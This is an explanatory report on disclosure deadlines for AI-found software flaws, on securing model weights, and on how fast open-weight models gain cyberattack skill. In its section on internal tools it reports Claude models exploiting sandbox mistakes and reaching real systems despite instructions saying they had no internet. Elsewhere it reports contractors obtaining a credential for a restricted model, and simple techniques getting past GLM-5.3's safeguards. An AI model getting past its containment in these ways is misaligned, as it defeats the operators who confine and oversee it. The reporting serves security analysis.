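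Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Earlier in 2026, VulnCheck counted ten unpublished findings that had passed the 90-day limit and another 168 that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious reports were overdue and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Makers will take a 30-day deadline more seriously if Anthropic publishes those reports on time.

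### One flaw under each rule

Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw on March 1, 2027. The table shows when the details become public under each rule if the maker never fixes the flaw, fixes it in 20 days, or fixes it in 55. The third row applies Project Zero's 2028 deadline to the same dates for comparison.

| Rule | Never fixed | Fixed March 21 | Fixed April 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old (90 + 30) | May 30 | April 20 | May 25 |
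| Project Zero, from February 2027 (60) | April 30 | April 30 | April 30 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 (30) | March 31 | March 31 | March 31 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | March 31 | Full details about April 20 | March 31 |

With a 14-day extension, Anthropic's March 31 dates become April 14.

The entry for a fix on March 21 depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy. Under one sentence, Anthropic shares details with defenders after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", which would mean March 21. Under another, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which would mean April 20. VulnCheck called the same two sentences contradictory when the periods were 90 and 45 days. They are compatible if Anthropic first publishes only what defenders need and the rest later.

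Project Zero's old rule could discourage makers from fixing bugs quickly. Users had 30 days between the fix and the details no matter how soon the fix came, so working faster only brought publication forward. In the example, shipping on March 21 instead of April 25 moved publication 35 days earlier. With a fixed publication date, users get all the time the maker saves. They have 40 days to install the March fix before the details appear, but only five days for the April fix.

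This reward shrinks as the deadline gets shorter. Under the 60-day rule, a maker that ships a fix within 30 days gives its users more time to install it than the old rule did. No maker can do this under the 30-day rule, because even a fix on the first day leaves only 29 days. Many users will be late in any case, since the median repair time Verizon reports is 43 days. But if attackers can work out a bug from its fix as fast as Silvanovich assumes, users are in danger from the day the fix comes out, and the later publication date matters less.

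### Whether severity should matter

Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when it sets a disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much a flaw can hurt users, but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed, but attackers can still find it.

The argument holds for an agent that searches a whole program and reports whatever it finds. It is weaker for people, who tend to look where a successful attack would be most valuable. Even if severity has no effect on discovery, a maintainer with more reports than they have time to handle still needs to know which to fix first, and Anthropic's two deadlines provide an order.

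The organizations disagree partly because their reports differ. Project Zero reports only serious flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, so most of its reports would probably get the same deadline anyway. Anthropic sends thousands of findings, some of them minor, to projects that often have few people.

A drawback of Anthropic's approach is that the severity rating becomes worth arguing about. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. In the example above, a maintainer who rates the flaw as medium moves publication from March 31 to April 15, one day later than the usual extension would.

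The developers of curl use severity in the opposite way. In October 2026, they asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity on the public issue tracker and to keep only more serious ones private. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants other projects to do something similar. A minor flaw in curl can therefore be public on the first day, whereas Anthropic's policy keeps minor flaws private longer than serious ones because it wants maintainers to repair the serious ones first. Curl's developers want to make the effort of keeping a flaw secret only where secrecy might prevent real harm.

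### OpenAI's plan and government rules

OpenAI's plan for critical flaws, which it drew up after the PHP response, has stages instead of a fixed deadline, and Zorz describes five. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also have leading models search for ways around the fix and for similar flaws. Second, organizations that protect many users get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defense, and a security company might write filters that block the attack. Third, the group brings in governments. Fourth, once the plans for the fix and its disclosure are settled, the maintainers tell more companies. Fifth, after the release, everyone publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

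The maintainers decide who learns of the flaw early, based on whom an organization protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only the information its job requires. The group reconsiders the timing if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if stalled repairs put users at greater risk.

Wide early notice prepares more defenders before the release, but each added participant could be the source of a leak. OpenAI hasn't settled how to balance the two, and is asking maintainers, researchers and operators about this and about how long disclosure windows should be.

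A 30-day deadline would also be hard to meet for a flaw like PHP's. PHP received Calif's report on August 11 and released the fix 71 days later, too late for either a 30-day or a 60-day deadline. A firm date might have sped up the work, and either company could have made an exception. But the developers had already made the fix their top priority, so they probably could not have cut the time by more than half.

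Governments have mostly focused on what happens after a fix or an attack. In the United States, CISA's directive BOD 26-04 tells federal agencies how to prioritize security updates. Bressers summarizes it as patching flaws by their actual risk instead of their general severity score. He expects many company policies and audit standards to take years to catch up, if they ever do. Until then, customers will keep demanding immediate fixes for flaws that nobody is likely to attack.

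The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to report attacks on flaws in those products, starting September 11, 2026. A maker has 24 hours after learning of an attack to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The duty concerns flaws already under attack, so it doesn't limit how long a maker can go without acting on a private report. But it does mean that more people may know about a flaw before a fix exists.

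### Too many reports for the people who fix them

The most common objection to shorter deadlines is that many maintainers are volunteers who already can't keep up. By November 2, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports of flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629. Many of the reports were recent, so the final share patched will be higher. Still, if repairs don't speed up, Anthropic will publish many unfixed flaws under a 30-day deadline.

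The objection predates AI. When Linux distributors were debating how long embargoes should last, Seifried (2012), who worked on Red Hat's security team, warned in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* against pressing volunteers to respond faster. Seifried thought this would probably harm users much more in the long term than a few flaws leaking early.

AI companies answer that they can supply help along with the reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a program with Trail of Bits in which security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. It acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users." Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where it can and agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers some maintainers free scans and six months of free access to Claude.

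This help reduces the work of understanding reports and drafting fixes, but the maintainer still has to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything for users. A promise to agree on a pace can also undermine deadlines meant to keep flaws from staying private for long. If a project can handle only five reports a month, Anthropic has to hold the others back, and their 30 days don't begin until it sends them. Users remain exposed to those flaws in the meantime.

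Bressers tells maintainers that open-source licenses provide software "as is", so a volunteer owes nobody a fix by a given date. A company that needs one sooner can offer the volunteer a job or a donation. This takes pressure off the maintainer, but users still have software with an unfixed flaw.

### Products that take longer to fix

Some makers can write a fix quickly but can't deliver it quickly. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *How to fix a bug in a fix* that when a flaw is urgent, makers rarely lose much time assessing the report or writing the patch, and testing and delivery usually take longest. Users can soon replace a bad update to a phone app, but a bad update to the phone itself can leave it unable to start or receive a repair, and then somebody has to send it back. Makers therefore release updates to a few users at a time and watch for problems, which is safer but slower.

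Long-standing design choices in update systems add further delay. Many devices check for updates only at set intervals, and some updates take effect only after a restart, which people tend to put off. Both Anthropic and Project Zero make allowances for such cases, though Project Zero rarely does. Silvanovich argues that makers have to plan for sudden disclosure anyway, because a friendly researcher may not be the first to find a flaw.

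The same reply is the main defense of publishing any unfixed flaw. Publication gives attackers the details, but it also warns users, who can then switch off a feature or disconnect a machine. If attackers were about to find the flaw themselves, publication does users little harm. This is plausible for PHP or Linux, which many people are searching with similar tools. It is much less plausible for a little-known industrial controller that only one research team has examined, because the published report may be what first leads attackers to the flaw. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, which is one reason the deadline isn't already 30 days.

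Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, argues for keeping people at the center of the process. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI can't outweigh the need for a process based on human trust. MuyLinux's Spanish-language article with the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), says experts have to confirm a finding, judge its real effect, develop a reliable fix, tell operators what to do and coordinate with one another.

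Red Hat publishes a flaw's details and its fix together on an agreed date. If the details leak earlier, the company tells the public immediately. Red Hat has a commercial interest in embargoes, because they let it prepare packages for paying customers before attackers know about the flaw. But the Copy Fail vulnerability supports its argument for coordination, because a day after the announcement CERT-EU knew of no distribution with a repaired package.

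However, an appeal to trust doesn't address Anthropic's claim about rediscovery. Even if everyone inside an embargo follows its rules, someone outside it could find the same flaw by running a model on the code. Careful coordination may be worth that risk for a flaw that affects hundreds of products, but the risk grows with every week it takes.

### Fixing flaws in public

Linux developers have made the most radical change. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes kernel rules that require researchers to treat any flaw they find with the help of AI as public from the start. The rules are based on the observation that several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day. Others are probably already working on an attack, so an embargo would only delay the fix.

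The researcher posts the fix on the public mailing lists with a description that omits how to exploit the flaw, and privately sends the maintainers the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw). For flaws found in other ways, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days.

Public fixes also get better checks. Several parts of the kernel project run automatic tests on posted changes, and an automated reviewer also checks them. A private fix misses these checks and appears on the public mailing lists later anyway. Bressers, describing the problem from a volunteer's point of view, says developers under an embargo can't use the public copy of the code or ask the community to review and test a change, and they have to remember who knows what about each flaw. He thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of the many steps.

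The weakness of the Linux approach is the patch gap. Keeping the reproducer private will slow some attackers, but Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced 39 of 100 Linux flaws from the code changes alone. Distributors also learn about the flaw only when everyone else does. Whether users are better off depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw without the fix. The people who wrote the rule have given no figures to support their observation about rediscovery.

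Bressers calls his predictions speculation and concedes that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. The curl policy reduces this risk by keeping serious reports private.

Projects that still use embargoes have to decide who gets early notice. In a public chat about Wasmtime, a program that runs code in isolation from the rest of a computer, Fallin and Schneidereit (2026) discussed replacing public warnings of coming security releases with a permanent private list. Companies had mainly used the warnings to ask for the fixes early, and a private list would let them get the fixes early without telling attackers that a fix was coming. Fallin worried that a permanent list would naturally grow. Schneidereit wanted a regular process in which nobody keeps a place on the list automatically.

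### Making fixes reveal less

Developers can also try to write fixes that reveal less about the flaw. A small patch is easy to review, but it shows exactly where the mistake is. Louis Nyffenegger of PentesterLab suggests that developers consider how much each patch reveals as well as whether it is correct. They could remove a capability that attacks depend on, which may reveal less than correcting one faulty line, or make the preparatory changes in an earlier, ordinary release.

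Nyffenegger saw people build working exploits for flaws in WordPress and in Fastjson, a Java library, before the original researchers published their full accounts. He is not arguing for secrecy in general, and he says he doesn't know whether open-source projects can hide the purpose of a fix without giving up the openness they depend on.

### Protecting users before a patch is ready

Faster releases shorten the patch gap without hiding anything. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to automate finding, sorting and repairing flaws in Chrome so that updates come out sooner. But if someone leaves the browser open for two weeks, the fixes don't take effect until it restarts.

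Some software makers can protect users before they have a patch. Silvanovich describes feature flags, which are switches in a program that its maker can change remotely. In 2019, Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw became public. Several companies can switch off a video or audio decoder if attackers start using a flaw in it, and calls continue with another decoder. Changing a flag is much quicker than releasing a patch because it involves sending very little data and the maker can test each setting in advance.

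Meta's apps include two versions of the library they use for video calls, and a flag selects which one runs. If a new version causes trouble, Meta can move users back to the old one. Silvanovich suggests that a software maker could include two different libraries that do the same job, and switch to the second when someone finds a serious flaw in the first. This would take more testing, but the testing could be done before any emergency.

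These methods suit large companies that control both the program and a server it contacts. A switch still helps these companies only if they put it in the right place before anyone knew about the flaw, and users may lose a feature until the repair arrives. A volunteer who maintains a library such as cohttp usually has no server that could send the instruction to turn off the flawed code.

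## Hiding model weights, unreleased models and internal tools

An embargo on a flaw usually has to hold for weeks, but AI companies need to keep some secrets much longer. The most valuable are their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's involvement.

### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

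A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, close an abusive account or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could strip them out and distribute the altered model widely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risks of stolen weights as similar to those of weights that developers publish, except that a thief has no reputation or business to protect and may take no precautions. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of such a theft.

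A company can't replace leaked weights the way it can replace a leaked key. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the stolen model keeps working after the company has trained another. But a theft matters less as other developers catch up. Anthropic estimated in June that stealing Mythos Preview would have given a thief a lead of about 6 to 12 months.

### What is locked and what is only hidden

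Companies protect model weights mainly with access control, which restricts who can use them and how, and with encryption, which makes a copied file useless without the key. Both should work even if an attacker knows where the file is. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read them. *AI Security Priorities* proposes closing this gap with hardware that enforces the protection.

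Other facts about a model, such as where it runs and how the company built and guards it, are protected only by being hidden. An outsider can learn them by searching, guessing or talking to staff, and the company can't easily change them afterward. A closed model's answers can also reveal something about it. In September 2026, US agencies said that six Chinese companies had used large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

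Some companies also hide that a model exists. This protects the model very little, since knowing its name doesn't give an outsider access to it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The main drawback of such an announcement is that it may attract attackers who would otherwise have chosen other targets.

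### Security levels for weights and know-how

The best-known public guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack in its summary of the same name.

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that a company at security level 1 can fend off amateurs, and one at level 3 can resist cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a company that a foreign government has made a priority target. The speaker also says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

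Later work has built on the scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the top level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, data centers and chip suppliers, who are developing a standard for that level.

In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to the methods that companies use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The report lists 44 methods of attack. The experts consulted for it considered leaks through people highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Firewalls can't stop an employee from giving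 away an idea in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

This know-how is valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an idea that halves the computing power needed is equivalent to about eight months of the field's progress. As with a software flaw, the idea stays exclusive only until someone else discovers it.

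Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means that few people and few machines hold the complete method. Suppose 500 employees know a method and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of giving it away in a year. The chance that it leaks that year is 39%. If only 50 employees know it, the chance is about 5%.

Compartmentalizing research slows it, because people often make progress by discussing each other's work. At levels 4 and 5, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication. It could not arrange some of these without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which ideas justify these measures. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

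### What companies say about their protection

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 standards, which are partly meant to protect weights from theft. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standards cover attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and government programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. They don't cover governments that invent a new method of attack. The review criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it will devote to containment, with no measurable threshold.

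The standard still had this gap in August 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Risk Report that month described sophisticated insiders and government hackers with novel zero-day attacks as "out of scope". Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop these attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers had made no public commitments about weight security.

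On December 4, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's level 3. Other outlets repeated the story, including Hindustan Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but it doesn't contradict the main finding, since Anthropic had already acknowledged that it could not stop the most capable governments.

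### Measures that work against an informed attacker

Kerckhoffs's rule suggests testing whether each protection would still work if the attacker had a complete plan of the company's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists measures from a company-wide effort that began in early April, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The table pairs five of these measures with what an attacker would gain from knowing about them.

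| Measure | What an attacker gains from knowing about it |
|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with standing access to weights | A shorter list of accounts to target |
| Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default | Little, without finding an allowed route out |
| Internal services verify each other's identity | Little, without stealing a valid identity |
| Retired old configurations and shared services | Nothing, because they no longer exist |
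| Closer recording of activity on each machine | Possibly a way to avoid setting off alarms |

The first four pass the test, and decoys fail it completely. Identity checks between services are especially useful because they remove the assumption, common in older networks, that any program able to reach an internal service is allowed to use it. Recording activity passes only in part, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers an alarm can stay below the threshold. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep their alarm rules private.

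A limit on how much data can leave a building also protects model weights when everyone knows about it, because weights are large files. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the only connection out carries one megabit per second. Copying them would take about three months even if the thief used the whole connection, and the defenders would have that long to notice. The limit does almost nothing to protect know-how, because a few lines of code containing a valuable idea would get through in less than a second.

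Some weaknesses will take much longer to fix. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing facilities and the supply of hardware would probably take years.

### Three exposures at Anthropic in spring 2026

Three incidents at Anthropic within a month, none of which exposed model weights, show what happens when a company relies on obscurity, perhaps without realizing it.

The first concerned drafts for the company's website. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on March 26 that close to 3,000 unpublished files were publicly accessible. Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and anyone who knew how to request the files could get them without a login. The drafts' only protection was that nothing linked to them. They described an unreleased model, later announced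 as Mythos Preview, and a private retreat for chief executives. After Fortune told Anthropic of the problem, the company closed access to the files and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of the publishing system.

Companies made this kind of mistake before AI agents existed. In 2018, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch in a file that listed the pages of its website. But Nolan points out that AI coding tools make such files easier to find, because they can write a program to search a whole collection and notice how a company names its files. There is no sign that anyone used an agent to find Anthropic's drafts.

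Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The release exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the release contained internal source code and called it a packaging error. The code covered the harness, which includes some of the instructions and limits that govern the model's behavior. An early version of the product had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

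Customers already had a version of this program on their own computers. Companies normally scramble such code before shipping it so that it is hard to read, and Anthropic had relied on this. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the faulty release included a file for translating the scrambled code back into readable form. Developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. The leak probably saved determined readers some work, but agents that can find flaws in compiled Windows programs would not have needed much help with scrambled code. The leak also gave outsiders more evidence of the unannounced model, less than a week after the drafts did.

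In the most serious of the three incidents, outsiders used Mythos Preview itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

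Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

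A correct guess would have been useless if the system had checked whether that contractor was allowed to use Mythos Preview. The location was the last barrier, and the company's earlier habits made it predictable, just as numbering machines from 1 upward makes their names predictable.

Anthropic's Risk Report in August gave more detail about what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, which matches the time between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's report. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. It said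 nobody had taken weights or customer data.

If both accounts describe the same incident, a flaw gave the contractors a working credential, and the restricted model's only remaining protection, an unpublished address, also failed.

### Internal tools and the agents that read about them

Many organizations have internal tools that are safe mostly because few people remember them. The blog post *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki* describes an undocumented endpoint (an address where one program accepts requests from others) that can reissue refunds. Any internal program can get the credential the endpoint requires, because the designers assumed that only people who already knew about the endpoint would call it.

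In the example, nothing goes wrong for ten years. Then a colleague connects an AI agent to the company's internal documents to answer questions from new staff. A junior engineer asks how refunds work. The agent combines an old diagram, a chat pasted into a manual and an unfinished report on a past failure, and replies with a full description of the endpoint and how to call it. A person could have done the same, but it would have taken days of reading and nobody had a reason to try.

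The danger is greater if the agent can act as well as read. Companies often give an agent a single account with all the permissions that any of its users might need, so the agent can do things that no individual employee can. The blog post recommends that an agent act only with the permissions of the person making the request. It also suggests asking whether each endpoint would be safe if its address were on the front page of the public documentation.

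It also recommends giving agents a separate, carefully chosen set of documents. This would prevent some accidents, but it is another way of hiding information, and it fails as soon as someone connects a different tool to the full archive. The document set also takes staff time to maintain. Permission checks at the endpoint keep working regardless of what the agent has read.

The refund example is only an illustration, but Anthropic has documented agents using openings that nobody told them about. When it reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found that models had used various mistakes in the setup of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. None of these compromised outside systems. In three incidents Anthropic reported on July 30, Claude models in security tests gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Their instructions said they had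 no internet access, but someone had left a connection open in another company's test environment.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. These models were running without their usual restrictions on hacking, in tests that reward persistence, so an office assistant is probably less likely to behave this way. Still, a company can't assume that an agent will overlook an opening that its instructions don't mention. Anthropic also found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown access controls and monitoring designed for people.

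### Attacks on AI products

Outsiders are also attacking the software that companies use to build and run AI. Of the 495 known exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 28 (about 6%) were in AI products. Garrity lists tools for building models, distributing computing work, routing requests to models and running agents. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws.

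These products attract attackers because companies connect them to confidential data and important systems, and because many are easy to take over from outside. VulnCheck saw attackers break into LangFlow, a program for building AI applications. They collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move on to other machines. Garrity thinks the credentials were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Anyone who steals such a credential can use a closed model at the owner's expense without needing the weights.

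Many of the products are open source, so their makers were not hiding the design. Their users had benefited from attackers' lack of interest, but attackers are becoming interested as the products become common. Hiding the server doesn't help much either, as the decoys that imitated Ollama showed. CISA's catalog is an incomplete guide for owners, since at the time of Garrity's report it included neither of the LangFlow flaws that VulnCheck saw under attack.

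### Whether companies should publish their security measures

Publishing how a company guards its models lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it also helps attackers plan. One way to decide what to publish, based on Swire's model, is to compare how much each side would learn. Attackers gain little from reading that a company blocks outgoing traffic by default, while customers, governments and other developers can learn from it, and security specialists can judge whether it is enough. Attackers would gain more from alarm rules, the names of people with access to weights, or a weakness that the company hasn't fixed.

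In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside companies that vetted them often did so poorly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of these companies before April. The platforms' only protection was that such a person didn't know the filters were off.

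Anthropic's software searched the old conversations for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Announcing the gap while it was open would have invited the misuse Anthropic feared. Anthropic says it published afterward partly to give other developers a reason to check for the same mistake.

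A published description would not have revealed this gap earlier, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Its February Risk Report had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. Outsiders who read only a company's account of its defenses can judge whether the plan is sensible, but not whether the company follows it. Finding that out requires an independent inspection of the systems, and the dispute over RAND's rating shows that the public can settle little without one.

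Being open about failures can still build trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report a moderately positive update because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. His judgment depended on the company not having left out the worst.

Readers can't check that condition, because the company chooses what to black out and a redaction made for security looks the same as one made to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft of the report with internal records and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had blacked out the whole account of an important incident when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but a review by the company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside review.

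An auditor with full access could publish a verdict without revealing sensitive details. This would give the public most of what it needs and give attackers little, although the auditor would be one more party who could leak those details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so when the August report came out.

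## Forecasts of the exposure window

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at building attacks. Forecasts about what AI can do have often come true early like this, but forecasts about what attackers will do with it have come true later or only in part.

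### What AI can do

In its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to stay involved. "Unlikely" is one of the forecast's set phrases, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

Three months later, according to Schneier on Security, Anthropic reported stopping someone who had used Claude to automate a whole attack, including deciding how much money to demand. By August 2026, criminals and spies were using ARTEX, the free program that coordinates several agents. The NCSC didn't define "advanced", so it's unclear whether these cases refute the forecast.

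The NCSC was more clearly wrong about who would benefit. It expected that in the near term only highly capable states would use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Other groups did rely on such models, but the models improved faster than the agency seems to have expected, although it had warned that "technical surprise is likely".

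*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, written after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, predicted that agents would drastically change exploit development "within the next few months" and that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have the same abilities nine months later. The essay assumes that most flaws are variations on documented themes, so finding them is a search problem that suits a language model.

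Its main evidence was the work of Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, whose team had found 500 serious flaws with Opus 4.6 and a very simple script, then validated them. Carlini also found one in Ghost, a popular content management system. Garrity later listed Ghost among the products in which attackers had exploited a flaw found by AI.

The first forecast came true in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of tests. This is a fair reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but a second model with similar abilities in the same month also supports the essay's forecast.

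The second forecast came true in four months instead of nine. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks.

### How long restricted models stay ahead

When a company restricts a model to selected defenders, they can search with it before attackers have anything as good. The length of that head start depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

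Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different tests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations.

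AISI cautioned that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated much of it in August. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held the weights back for two weeks because of the risk.

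Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the figures from these tests. Given known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, the two scored 4% and 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

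One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 was still behind the best models of its day. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

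The latest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The index therefore rates GLM-5.3 lower than Anthropic's two tests do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that releasing weights is dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

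If Barry's gap holds, an open-weight model should match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, in December 2026 or January 2027.

Attackers will also face fewer restrictions when they use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. As with stolen weights, nobody can recall the copies if the forecasts of harm prove right.

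### What attackers have done with it

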